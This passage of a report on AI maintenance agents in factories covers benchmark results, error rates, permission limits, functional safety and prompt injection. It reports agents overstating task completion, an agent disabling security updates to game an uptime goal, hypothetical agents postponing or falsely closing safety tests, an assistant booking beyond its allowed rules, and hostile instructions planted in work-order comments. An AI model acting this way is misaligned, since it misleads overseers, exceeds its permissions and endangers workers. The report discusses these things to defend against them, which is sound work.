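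Kim tried several remedies. Telling the model to weigh the two sources and not defer automatically to either cut harmful acceptances from 15 to 6 but raised missed corrections from 140 to 161. Reminding the model of its first diagnosis eliminated harmful acceptances, but missed corrections rose to 215 and accuracy fell to 72.2%. With four of the models, more reasoning effort improved their own diagnoses by 5.2 points but the combined answers by only 2.2 points, a gain that could be due to chance.

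Better evidence helped more, at least against bad advice. In tests on bearings, Kim gave the models deliberately wrong diagnoses. Models that had seen only a general summary of the vibration often abandoned a correct answer. When the summary also listed the frequencies at which each fault appears and how strong they were in the signal, the rate of such switches fell by about 25 percentage points on average. Regrouping the chemical plant's measurements by subsystem brought no comparable benefit, probably because it added no new physical information.

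Another plant might see a smaller shortfall, because Kim chose a specialist that erred and disagreed with the language models often enough to make the experiment informative. The prompt also said that the specialist's diagnosis was not physical evidence, which may have led the models to discount it. On real bearing data, 18 of 22 comparisons were inconclusive, three favoured the stronger single source and one favoured the combination.

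The language models in this test had no plant history, whereas the agent in the pump example had information about the replaced coupling, which the fault classifier could not detect from vibration alone. Kim's results are therefore evidence against using a language model for a second reading of the same signal, but they do not show how well it would judge a classifier's answer against maintenance records.

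### Finding the right data and the right order

In both studies, the agent was told which data to examine, but technicians seldom specify this in their requests. Li and colleagues included the problem of finding the right data in PHMForge, a set of 99 tasks on engines, bearings, motors, gearboxes and batteries. The tasks ranged from estimating remaining life to checking compliance with safety standards, and the agents had 39 tools built on published methods.

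Claude Code running Opus 4.6 performed best, completing 80.8% of the tasks. With Sonnet 4.5, it completed 64.6%. Li and colleagues compare these scores with a threshold of about 85% that adoption studies cite for unsupervised work. That threshold is of limited use because no single value can suit both a wrong report and a wrong release.

Most failures involved sensible tool calls in the wrong order. An agent might, for example, choose a repair date before estimating how long the part will last. In a separate test of smaller open models on 25 of the tasks, 23% of the runs contained a sequencing error. Several experiments show how much the score depends on the test conditions.

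| Change in conditions | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| The agent must find the data instead of receiving them | 74.6% | 53.3% |
| The agent loses all specialist tools | 80.8% | 25% |
| The task moves from bearings to motors | 84.1% | 42.7% |
| Battery tasks in casual wording: documents replace tools | 80.6% | 48.6% |
| Battery tasks in precise wording: documents replace tools | 91.7% | 73.6% |

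When the agents had to find the data, they chose the wrong dataset, looked in the wrong file location or extracted the wrong measurements. A request about "Battery 5" is harder to match to a record than one that gives the exact identifier.

The battery comparison tested retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a document collection and adds the most relevant passages to the model's input. One agent received passages from written telemetry reports and maintenance manuals, while the other had tools to run calculations on the data. The agent with calculation tools succeeded in all three runs of each of the five tasks about remaining life, while the RAG agent did so on only one task. Five tasks is a very small sample, but the result makes sense because a forecast needs a calculation that no manual contains.

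Removing irrelevant tools raised the completion rate by 12.4 points, because agents had been choosing tools by superficial resemblance. Some called a weather tool whenever a request mentioned "environmental conditions". A plant can easily apply this finding by giving each agent only the tools its job requires.

Having a model criticise its own work in a second pass did not reliably help. On the smaller set of tasks, one open model's score rose from 56% to 68%, while another scored 80% without the second pass and 64% with it, though the 64% run left out some tasks. Checking forecasts against known outcomes worked better. When Li and colleagues dropped this requirement, the apparent completion rate rose from 81.0% to 99.7%, but 31% of the claimed successes were false, with errors three to five times the permitted size. Because the check needs known outcomes, a plant can use it only on past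 failures, not when a new alarm goes off.

PHMForge probably overstates agents' ability in one respect. It revised or dropped any task that its tools could not solve, so agents seldom had to recognise that they lacked the means to answer. Some of the tools also use the same algorithms that produced the correct answers.

### Rigid plans, work orders and unfinished jobs

AssetOpsBench does test whether agents proceed without adequate data, as in the task about the switched-off chiller. Patel and colleagues used its 141 tasks to compare two ways of organising an agent. Both had four subordinate agents, for sensor data, failure modes, forecasting and work orders. In the first design, a supervising agent called them one at a time and decided what to do next after each result. In the second, a planner wrote out all the steps before the work began.

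The supervisor completed up to 65% of the tasks, and the planner completed up to 46%. GPT-4.1's completion rate fell from 65% to 38% when it had to plan ahead, probably because a plan written in advance cannot account for unexpected data, such as a week of zero readings.

Two smaller models did well on sensors, failure modes and forecasting but badly on work orders. Granite 3.3, with 8 billion parameters, completed 52 of 65 tasks in the first three areas but only 2 of 36 work-order tasks. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, completed 50 of 65 and 7 of 36. Work-order tasks require an agent to filter, count and group years of records, and an error at any stage makes the result wrong. An average score would hide this weakness, so a plant that wants to run a small model on its own hardware should test it on work orders separately.

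Patel and colleagues also ran an automated search of 881 recorded runs for failures that an existing list of 14 types did not cover. It found 122 cases of overstated completion, in which an agent reported a task as done when it was not. At most about one run in seven had this fault, but in maintenance it can lead to a job being closed before the work is done. In another 160 cases, the agent met an error and did not recover.

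In about a tenth of cases, an agent had failed to ask for clarification. As one remedy, Patel and colleagues let the subordinate agents ask the supervisor questions at any point, and Llama 4 Maverick's completion rate rose from 59% to 66%.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and their scores are now out of date. *Argo-Bench* (2026) offers a more recent comparison, though it tests agents on company data workflows rather than machines. Claude Opus 5.5 scores highest, ahead of GPT-6 Astra, which was the strongest agent in NextUnit-Bench. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 12.8 points higher than its predecessor, so even a score from the previous model generation can be badly out of date.

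Reasoning effort also looks more useful in *Argo-Bench* than in Kim's test. Opus gained 17 points when its effort rose from low to medium, and another 10 over the next two steps. This may be because long tasks with many records leave more room for careful work than a choice between two diagnoses. However, Muse Spark 1.3 made about 250 model calls per task, three times as many as Opus, and did not score higher.

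### Letting a database do the counting

If an agent loses track of items while it counts or matches records, a database can do that work instead. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru rebuilt the AssetOpsBench data as a knowledge graph, a database that stores things and the named links between them. A chiller, for example, links to its sensors, and each sensor links to the failures it can reveal.

An ordinary agent asked how many events a chiller had in 2019 might read hundreds of records and count them. In the new arrangement, the language model only translates the question into a database query. The database does the counting and returns the same answer every time it runs that query.

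With GPT-4, this raised the share of correct answers from 65% to 82% on 139 tasks. Two newer models both reached 83%, which suggests that the data arrangement mattered more than the model. On work orders, GPT-4o answered 32 of 36 tasks correctly. On the most complex tasks, it answered only 8 of 20 correctly, mainly because 12 of those 20 needed a forecast or an anomaly calculation that no database query can supply.

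Mandarapu and Kunkunuru also wrote fixed programs that recognise each type of question and need no language model. These got 137 of the 139 tasks right (99%), averaging 63 milliseconds each. The score is much less impressive than it looks, because they wrote the programs for this benchmark and 53 of the answers came from prepared knowledge without any query to the graph.

The 17-point gain for GPT-4 is also less certain than it looks. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru work for the company behind the graph database, and they ran each test once. Under the benchmark's own scoring method, GPT-4.1's task completion rose only from 0.65 to 0.71, and that comparison used different judges. They improved their prompts over three versions on the same tasks, which may have fitted the system to the test. They did not test an ordinary relational database, which many plants already have and which can count just as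 reliably.

The first version described the database to the model with the wrong field names, and only 30% of the answers about failure modes were right. Correcting the description raised this to 93%. An engineer who saw only the first result might have blamed the model and bought a more expensive one.

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru had a language model add likely failure modes for ten types of equipment missing from their graph database. With these additions, the graph supported correct answers to 72 of 88 questions. Each added fact is labeled as coming from a language model. Without the label, a later agent could mistake an invented failure mode for one observed at the plant.

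### How errors accumulate over many steps

Suppose a job takes n steps, each succeeds with probability p, the errors are independent, and nobody corrects them. The chance that the whole job is right is then

pⁿ

If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a 20-step job succeeds with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Twenty steps is a realistic length, since the agents in the welding study averaged between 15 and 32 tool calls per reworded question.

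| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

To get 99% of 20-step jobs right, an agent would need a 99.95% success rate per step. A plant can also reduce the number of steps. One tool that returns the most worn weld in a batch replaces most of the calls in the welding test. If a check catches and corrects nine in ten errors as they occur, a 99% success rate per step becomes 99.9%, and the success rate for the whole 20-step job rises from 82% to 98%.

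Real errors are not independent, and this changes which remedies work. In PHMForge's casually worded battery tasks, the agent with tools succeeded in 80.6% of single runs. It succeeded three times in a row on 79% of the tasks, compared with the roughly 52% expected if its failures had been independent. Nearly all of the failures came from the same few tasks, partly because Li and colleagues had set the model to vary its answers as little as possible.

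Running such an agent three times and taking the majority answer would therefore achieve little. If the errors were independent, this would raise accuracy from 82% to 91%, but GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong answer about the welds in all three attempts. However, a plant can find recurring failures in testing, then repair the tool or stop giving the agent that type of question.

### How many trials are enough

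A test without failures does not prove that an agent never fails. Suppose its true failure rate is 0.1%. The chance that it completes n independent trials without a failure is 0.999ⁿ. A plant that wants to claim a rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence must run enough trials to push this chance down to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives a quick estimate of 3,000 trials. If one failure occurs during testing, the plant needs about 4,700 trials in total.

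By the same reasoning, 18 correct answers out of 18 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 15%. GPT-4.1's 60 out of 60 after the change of setting is compatible with a rate of up to about 5%, and even a perfect score on all 99 PHMForge tasks would be compatible with a rate of up to 3%. At 3%, an agent that handled 100 work orders a week would get about three wrong.

How long 3,000 trials take depends on how often the agent makes the decision. An agent that drafts five work orders a day would need 600 days. A station that inspects a housing every 30 seconds would need 25 hours, but those housings would share one batch of plastic, one set of lights and perhaps one mould. The trials would be far from independent, and the station might still fail when the colour of the plastic changes.

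The count also applies only to the system that the plant tested, and a new model version may perform worse. In *ContractBench* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, GPT-5 passed 70.7% of episodes, GPT-5.1 passed 48.5%, and GPT-5.2 passed 74.8%. A supplier's update from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 would therefore have cut an agent's successes on these tasks by almost a third. Trials alone can hardly provide enough evidence for a plant to rely on an agent for rare and dangerous decisions.

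### From a benchmark score to a plant

Few plants can run thousands of trials before choosing an agent, so buyers look at published scores. These scores help buyers choose only if agents that do well on the benchmark also do well on other equipment.

*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition with 149 registered teams. Entrants could see their scores on 11 public tasks, and the organisers then ran the best entries on 11 hidden tasks about other kinds of equipment. Every team used the same language model, and there were two separate tracks, for planning and execution.

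In planning, teams that scored well on the public tasks also tended to score well on the hidden ones, with a rank correlation of 0.69 among 20 entries (1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation). Average scores still fell from 54% on the public tasks to 43% on the hidden ones. In execution, the correlation among 13 entries was −0.13, so the public ranking did not usefully predict the hidden one. The public leader dropped from 73% to 45%, while two teams rose from 45% to 64%.

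With only 11 tasks, chance could explain much of this. A fall from 73% to 45% is a fall from 8 correct tasks to 5. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, calculate that the true correlation in execution could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.64 and 0.45. The result is therefore weak evidence that good agents fail elsewhere, but it does give buyers good reason not to choose an agent based on an 11-task ranking.

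The competition's scoring formula also affected the results. One component meant to count for 10% of the score had almost no effect, because the organisers had left it on a scale from 0 to 1 while the others ran from 0 to 100. They later tried 80 plausible weightings, and the official winner came first in only 44% of them. The best execution entries used existing architectures and added safeguards around the model, such as cleaning up its output, limiting its input and providing a fallback when a step failed.

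*Beyond Static Leaderboards* proposes ranking agents by how well their results carry over to new conditions. An evaluator might rank them on chillers, then check whether the order holds for hydraulic pumps, or when the requests are reworded and the machines renamed. This would be an improvement, but it still only compares one test with another. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data linking benchmark rankings to results in working plants, such as false alarms, incidents or how often operators override the agent.

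Differences in results between kinds of equipment suggest that a single score can mislead. AssetOpsBench tested its agents on further sets of tasks. A domain expert judged more than 90% of the answers correct on 42 tasks from a live deployment, but the completion rate was 26.7% on 15 tasks about the compressor of a metro train.

A plant can get a more relevant figure by adapting the welding test to its own equipment. The test needs a monitoring model that always returns the same output for the same item, a clear identifier for each item, and questions whose answers follow from a stated rule. Engineers could take a few hundred questions that technicians asked last year, write scripts to compute the answers, and include cases with switched-off machines, missing readings and similarly named pumps. They should also score the specialist model on its own, since Kim's language models looked useful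 until someone compared them with the specialist model alone. Questions without a computable answer, such as whether a repair can wait until spring, still need an experienced person's judgment.

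## Limits on what an agent may do, and protection that does not depend on it

Testing cannot rule out rare, dangerous errors, so a plant also has to limit the damage an error can do. If an agent misreads the cooling pump's vibration but can only draft work orders, it wastes some of a planner's time. If it also controls the pump's speed, the same misreading could spoil a night's production. The plant also needs protection that keeps working even when the agent and all the limits on it have failed.

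### Grading each action

Suppose the pump has a variable-speed drive, and a switch in the water line shuts off the mould heaters when the flow falls too low. The switch is an interlock, a device that stops or blocks an operation when conditions are unsafe. It protects the operators, because water trapped in an overheated mould can turn to steam and burst a hose.

Before giving an agent access to this equipment, engineers can grade each action by the severity of a mistake, how far the plant could reverse it and the time available to intervene. People can prevent the harm only if

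time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until harm

If someone halved the pump's speed, the moulds might overheat in six minutes. A temperature alarm takes two minutes to sound, the operator needs three to find the cause, and the moulds need two to respond once the flow is back. This adds up to seven minutes, so an alarm is not enough, and something has to block the command before it reaches the pump.

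The table gives one reasonable arrangement, with costs from the earlier repair example where they apply.

| Action | Harm if it is wrong | Can the plant undo it? | Time to intervene | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read sensor data and repair history | Plant data may leak | Not after a leak | Little or none | Read-only, from a copy |
| Draft a work order | A planner loses time | Yes | Days | Free, up to a daily number |
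| Order an inspection | A technician's visit, perhaps $200 | Until the visit | Hours | Free, up to a daily sum |
| Order a repair that stops the line | $20,000 | Until technicians stop the pump | Hours | A planner approves |
| Postpone a repair | A $200,000 breakdown | Until the pump fails | Unknown | A planner approves, with an expiry date |
| Change the speed within a tested range | Warped housings | The speed, but not the housings | Hours, if changes are slow | Fixed checks, with approval at first |
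| Stop the pump or leave the tested range | Overheated moulds | Only partly | Minutes | Operators only |
| Postpone the interlock's test | Injury, if the interlock has failed unnoticed | Until the flow fails | Unknown | A safety engineer only |
| Bypass the interlock or change its limit | Injury | No | Seconds or none | No access |

Postponing a test belongs near the bottom, even though it looks like paperwork, because nobody can tell how much time is left. The grades also depend on the equipment. A small speed change that warps a few housings here could be far more dangerous on a pump that cools a chemical reactor.

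### Enforcing the limits outside the model

These limits should sit in ordinary software between the model and the plant's systems, where the model cannot change them. Writing them into the agent's instructions is a weak defence, since agents may bypass such instructions to achieve their objectives, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn.

The simplest limit is a read-only account, because the database then rejects every write request from the agent, including mistaken ones. The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and keys, with only the access its job requires. If an agent shared a technician's login, investigators could not tell which of the two had postponed a repair. The agencies also suggest separate roles, such as a "Reader" that gathers information and an "Actuator" that carries out actions. An agent should not be able to extend its own access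 or edit the logs.

The software should check permissions at every request, because a check that runs only when the agent starts would miss a permission withdrawn later. The software should also check who is asking. Otherwise, a visitor who may only view records could get an agent with wider access to change a pump's speed. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, because a trusted program uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

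Engineers can set permitted ranges and rates of change for the actions the agent may take. If tests show that the housings stay sound at 85% to 100% of the pump's normal speed, the software can reject any speed outside that range. It can also limit changes to two percentage points an hour. An agent that wrongly kept lowering the speed would then take seven and a half hours to go from normal speed to the bottom of the range, which would give staff most of a shift to notice. The rate limit alone would not be enough, because the agent could eventually reach any speed in small steps.

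Spending limits need a daily total as well as a maximum for each order, or the agent could split a large purchase into small ones. In the example of 1,000 machines, an agent that ordered a $200 inspection for each of the roughly 50 daily false alarms would spend $10,000 a day. A cap of ten inspections a day would limit the cost to $2,000. But the cap could also block an inspection that matters, so the software should pass the remaining alarms to a person rather than discard them.

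Before a work order goes out, fixed rules can check that the pump exists, the spare part fits it, the job includes isolating the power and the line is free at the scheduled time. Another rule can catch many orders for the wrong pump by comparing the pump on the order with the one that triggered the alarm, but rules like these cannot verify the diagnosis.

Limits on process settings need more thought, because equipment takes time to respond. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on the subject. It describes a supervising function that keeps an AI system inside a safe range, sometimes called a safety cage, and explains why a simple limit on the system's output is often unsuitable. For the moulds, a better rule allows a lower pump speed only if

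T + r × d < limit

where T is the temperature now, r is how fast it is rising, and d is how long the moulds take to respond to more water. At 57°C, rising by 1°C a minute with a four-minute delay, the moulds will reach 61°C whatever anyone does. If the limit is 60°C, a rule that waited for 60°C would act too late.

The report also warns that tight limits can make an AI system behave just like the limiter, which leaves no reason to have the AI. For example, if the pump may run only between 89% and 91% of its normal speed, a plant gains almost nothing from letting an agent choose the speed.

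### Approval, rollback and fallback

At an approval gate, the software stores the agent's proposal and waits for a person to decide. It should carry out exactly what that person approved, and the approval should expire, because a speed that was safe for yesterday's product may be wrong for today's. The next section covers how well people judge such proposals.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest requiring several agents to agree before a moderate-stakes action, and also requiring a person's approval before a high-stakes one. Agreement is a weak safeguard if the agents share a model or data, because they may all make the same error. GPT-4.1 repeatedly made the same error in the welding test. A fixed rule or a different sensor provides more independent evidence.

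Rollback restores an earlier setting or an earlier version of the agent. For the pump, the software can record the old speed before each change and restore it automatically if no operator confirms the new one within an hour. Some actions cannot be rolled back. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) described a case outside industry, in which an AI assistant booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. Commenting on the case, the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC, 2026) listed poorly enforced boundaries among the causes of such behaviour. A booking system that checked the date of every request could have refused the early bookings.

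A plant also needs a fallback for when the agent stops or becomes unreliable. The fixed vibration alarm should keep running alongside the agent and report directly to the operators. The pump's ordinary controller should hold the last safe speed if no valid command arrives. If the fallback is manual work, staff need practice, because people who rely on AI can lose the skills to run equipment without it. Switching the agent off for a planned shift would test both the fallback equipment and the staff.

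### What the security agencies advise

On December 3, 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published the most complete official advice on AI in plant control systems. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate led the work. The advice has four principles: understand AI, consider its use in operational technology (OT), establish governance and assurance, and embed oversight and failsafe practices.

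Understanding AI means knowing how it fails and keeping enough skill to notice when it does. The agencies want OT staff to learn to check the software's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. For the pump, a technician might listen to the bearing before accepting a diagnosis. Owners should also settle who is responsible for the system at each stage, from design and purchase to operation.

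The agencies advise owners considering AI for OT to ask first whether an established technology would do the job. This fits the evidence on scripts and planners in the earlier sections. If owners choose AI, the agencies tell them to demand that suppliers disclose where AI models run, how they use plant data and whether the product works without a constant internet connection. Owners should also be able to switch AI features off. These terms are easier to get before a purchase, since some OT devices now come with AI built in.

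Governance and assurance cover responsibilities, audits and testing. A plant should test an AI system away from production, first on simple test equipment and then on realistic hardware. It should also set performance levels below which it returns to non-AI systems. Most technical standards for AI assume office computer systems, the agencies note, so a supplier's certificate may have little relevance to an AI system used on a pump.

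The agencies ask owners to list every AI component, log its inputs and outputs, and involve people in important decisions. Plants should limit active control by AI without a person in the loop. Safety thresholds or readings from alternative sensors should trigger human intervention where AI changes control logic. The agencies also want plants to plan in advance how to bypass or replace an AI system that fails.

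One of their most useful recommendations is to have the plant push readings out to an AI system instead of letting the system log in to the plant network and fetch them. The historian could send the pump's vibration readings to a database on the business network every minute through a one-way connection, and the agent would query that copy. Someone who took over the agent would then have no standing connection through which to reach the controller. However, the agent sees slightly old data and cannot adjust the pump through the same route. The arrangement also does not prevent false work orders, which can still send a technician to stop the wrong machine.

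The agencies say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because they can be unreliable and can invent plausible information. The agencies give no failure rates, so this is a judgement rather than a measured result, but it is a sound one given how often agents in the tests above missed data, invented inputs or kept a wrong diagnosis. It is less clear what counts as a safety decision. For example, a language model that ranks maintenance jobs may determine how long a faulty interlock stays in service, even though it does not operate the interlock.

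The same difficulty arises with the agencies' fictional generator. Its owner requires 30 days' warning of a failure, reliable detection, near-real-time processing, and access to past sensor readings and repair records. The data must be protected and take up no more than 80% of the network's capacity. Alarms must rarely be false and must give enough context to act on. The targets are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in overall equipment effectiveness, a common measure of how productively equipment runs.

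These targets are clear, but the only risk listed in the example is replacing equipment too early, and missed failures are left out. None of the success measures covers injuries, near misses or overdue safety tests. An agent could therefore improve all three measures for a year or two by postponing work that protects people. A plant that copies the example should also track the share of failures that came without warning and the number of overdue safety tests.

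All of this advice is voluntary. The May 2026 guidance on agents is stricter in one respect, since the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, that would allow an agent to draft work orders for a spare fan but probably not for critical equipment. A plant could reasonably judge risk by the action instead of the machine, as long as planners still read the drafts, because they can delete a bad one whichever machine it concerns.

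### The case for more autonomy

When an agent has to wait for people, a pump can fail at night while the agent's proposal sits in a planner's queue. Tired technicians also make mistakes that software does not. The agencies themselves accept that AI can improve efficiency and decision-making.

Letting an agent act without waiting for approval has little value in routine scheduling but could have a lot in an emergency, because the value of speed depends on how fast the fault develops. In the earlier example, the pump had a 7% chance of failing within nine months, and a failure cost $180,000 more than a planned repair. If that risk is spread evenly over the nine months, waiting eight hours for approval costs about $15 on average. If the pump instead has a 50% chance of failing within the next day, the same wait costs about $30,000 on average.

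However, many emergencies are too fast for an agent. At five seconds per tool call, the agents in the welding study would have needed one to three minutes for a typical question, while a flow switch can shut off a heater in well under a second. Agents have the clearest advantage with faults that develop over minutes or hours when nobody suitable is on duty. Even then, a plant can approve the response in advance. If vibration passes a high limit, a fixed rule can start a standby pump and call an engineer while the agent prepares the diagnosis.

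A lower error rate would be a stronger argument for autonomy, but CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate give no error rates for people or agents. Suppose technicians wrongly stop a healthy pump in 2% of decisions and an agent does so in 1%. The agent is better for a single pump. But suppose the line has two pumps, either of which can cool the moulds on its own. Two technicians deciding independently would wrongly stop both pumps in 0.04% of cases. If the agent applies the same mistaken reasoning to both, it stops both in up to 1% of cases, which is up to 25 times as often.

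Assuming that technicians make errors independently can understate how often they make the same mistake, since they may have learned the same bad habit. But software repeats an error faster and more exactly than people do, so an agent can make fewer mistakes on average and still cause more of the worst ones. A fixed rule against the agent stopping both pumps would keep much of the benefit. This supports giving agents more autonomy over actions whose effects are small and separate, and less where one conclusion could affect a whole line.

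### Functional safety

The heater interlock does not use a language model and should not depend on one. It performs a safety function, which keeps the equipment in a safe state or returns it to one when a particular hazard arises. Functional safety is the branch of engineering that makes such functions dependable. Its basic international standard, IEC 61508, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that have to act no more than once a year, each level limits the average probability of failure when needed; for those that act more often or continuously, it limits the rate of dangerous failures.

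| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour means about one dangerous failure in 114 years. The levels apply to the whole function, which here includes the flow switch, the logic that reads it and the contactor that cuts power to the heaters. If the contactor has welded shut, the heaters stay on even when the switch works correctly.

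The standard requires more than a success rate, so an agent that was right 99.95% of the time would not meet SIL 3 on that basis alone, although the figure falls within its range. Software fails whenever particular conditions arise, rather than at random as hardware does when it wears out, so engineers must also show that they specified, built and checked it in ways that prevent such failures. Nobody has a complete specification to check a language model against. The success rate would also be hard to establish, because showing a failure rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 failure-free trials, and an interlock may act only once in ten years.

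Independence gives protection most of its value. Suppose the cooling fails once every ten years and the interlock fails in 0.5% of those cases, which puts it in SIL 2. The heaters would then stay on without cooling once every 2,000 years on average. Multiplying the two figures in this way is correct only if the cooling and the interlock fail for unrelated reasons.

If they share a flow sensor, a sensor stuck at a normal reading could mislead the agent into slowing the pump and also stop the interlock from acting. Engineers call this a common cause failure. If it accounts for just 5% of the cooling failures, the chance that the interlock fails when needed is

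0.05 + 0.95 × 0.005 ≈ 5.5%

and the heaters stay on without cooling about once in 183 years, eleven times as often as before. The interlock therefore needs its own sensor, logic and power switch, and the agent should have no account on any of them. It may read the interlock's status through a one-way connection, so that it can report a fault.

### TR 5469 and the unfinished standards

Most mature safety standards do not cover AI, and some forbid it, according to the technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces. To help engineers decide what applies, the report grades both the type of AI technology and how it is used. Usage level A covers AI inside a safety system, and level B covers AI that helps to develop one. Level C covers AI outside the safety system that can still affect it indirectly, and level D covers AI that is kept separate so that it cannot affect the safety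 system.

The technology falls into class I if existing safety standards are enough to develop and review it, into class II if engineers can close the gaps with additional methods, and into class III if no known methods are sufficient. According to the report, deep learning models are more likely to belong in class II or III. The report does not classify large language models, but they seem to belong in class III, since no established method can verify how they will respond to every maintenance record. The report identified no adequate set of requirements for class III at any level from A to C.

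That leaves level D, where a plant can apply ordinary safety engineering to everything around the agent. To reach level D, the plant has to remove every way the agent could affect the interlock.

None of the documents that would settle these questions for AI is finished. IEC (2010) published the current second edition of IEC 61508-1, which covers general requirements, on April 30, 2010. IEC (2026) listed the third edition as still in development after voting closed on November 13, 2026. The third edition of Part 2, which covers hardware, is at the same stage and adds requirements on common cause failures and diagnostic functions. The 61508 Association, a British industry group, expects the new edition of IEC 61508 in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

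BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems. Part 1* summarises a draft of the new part 1, which applies to class I software and, in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440, to class II software. The draft does not cover class III software, although the hardware that runs such software can have a safety integrity level (SIL). A buyer could easily take a computer's SIL 2 certificate as evidence that a language model running on it gives correct answers, which it is not. The draft scope of the software part, BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems. Part 3*, also mentions class III software but does not make clear whether the standard would apply to it.

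ISO/IEC's TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, came out in January 2024 and only describes risks and methods. TS 22440 is meant to turn the same subject into requirements. The German standards body DIN still lists part 1 as a project in its entry *Artificial intelligence*. The scope of part 1 includes non-AI safety functions that protect a system using AI, as on the housing line. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which gives examples of application, was an ISO/IEC committee draft when its comment period closed on April 11, 2026.

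Plants can build a conventional interlock without waiting for these documents. Process plants such as refineries already have IEC 61511, a standard for their safety systems that IEC (2026) reissued as a complete set in June, and machinery has its own standards. But there is not yet a finished international standard for how to make a language model perform a safety function.

### Weakening protection without touching it

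Even an agent with no access to the interlock can make it less dependable. A flow switch that has stuck closed looks the same as one that works, because the flow is normal almost every day. To find the fault, a technician has to test the switch by lowering the flow and checking that the heaters switch off.

Suppose that such hidden faults occur at a constant rate λ and that each test finds and repairs them. At a time t after a test, the chance that the interlock has failed is about λt, as long as this is small. Over a test interval T, the chance rises from zero to λT, so its average is

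average chance of failure ≈ λT / 2

With λ = 1% a year and one cooling failure every ten years, the results are as follows.

| Time between tests | Average chance that the interlock fails when needed | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.5% (SIL 2) | 2,000 years |
| 2 years | 1.0% (SIL 1) | 1,000 years |
| 3 years | 1.5% (SIL 1) | 667 years |
| 5 years | 2.5% (SIL 1) | 400 years |

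An agent that postpones the yearly test until the third year therefore triples the risk. It never operates the interlock, and no alarm sounds.

The cost rule for repairs can lead an agent to postpone a test that should go ahead. Suppose a test costs $3,000 in lost production. Testing every year instead of every two years costs an extra $1,500 a year and prevents one accident every 2,000 years. If the agent counts only $200,000 of equipment damage per accident, the extra testing appears to save just $100 a year, so the agent postpones the test. If it counts $5 million per accident to allow for injuries, the saving is $2,500 a year and the test is worthwhile. As with the pump repair, an agent that relies on past bills will probably miss the larger figure.

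A goal of maximum uptime has the same effect, because the test stops the line. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give a similar example from computing, in which an agent told to maximise uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts. They call this specification gaming, meaning that the agent meets the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose.

The agent can also change how often the plant needs the interlock. TR 5469 gives an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand on a safety system as an example of level C. If the agent runs the pump closer to its limits to save energy, cooling failures might happen three times as often. If the interlock is also tested every three years, accidents would become nine times as frequent, or about one in 222 years. But an agent that finds worn pumps early and halves the number of cooling failures would also halve the number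 of accidents. Operators can benefit from that improvement without relying on it by leaving the interlock and its test interval unchanged.

An agent could also weaken protection through work orders. It might close the work order for a test that nobody carried out, merge it with a different job, or mark repeated alarms from the flow switch as noise. It might also book so many urgent jobs that the technicians never get to the test.

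The best defence is to keep safety tests out of the agent's control. The tests can be on a separate calendar that the agent may read but not change. Only a named safety engineer can postpone a test, with a written reason, a new date and temporary protection until then. Closing a test should require the measured result, such as the flow at which the heaters switched off. A monthly count of overdue tests would show whether other work is crowding out the tests, which permissions cannot prevent.

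### Corrupted readings and hostile text

The mistakes described so far were unintentional, but someone who wants to harm the plant could also mislead the agent by tampering with sensor readings or adding corrupt examples to a model's training data. The agent may then reason correctly from false data and still leave a failing pump in service. A broken sensor can have the same effect, so many of the defences are useful even if nobody attacks the plant.

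Range checks catch impossible readings but not plausible false ones. Comparing physically related measurements works better. If the reported flow stays constant while the pump's speed falls by a tenth, or vibration looks normal while the bearing grows hotter, at least one reading is probably wrong. The comparison helps most when the sensors use different wiring and accounts, since an intruder who controls the historian can alter every value in it consistently. For an expensive decision, a technician with a handheld instrument is a good independent check.

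Language models receive both instructions and data as text and may treat data as instructions, a weakness that older maintenance software lacks. A hostile instruction in a work order's comments, a supplier's manual or an email could therefore influence an agent that was only supposed to read the document. This is called prompt injection. Maintenance records are exposed to it because contractors, suppliers and many employees can write in them, and a comment can stay there for years before an agent retrieves it.

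The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend filtering inputs for malicious instructions and having agents consider how trustworthy each source is. Filters help, but an attacker can keep trying. A filter that stops 99% of hostile texts has a 63% chance of letting at least one through in 100 independent attempts. What the agent can do after a hostile text gets through is therefore the more important question.

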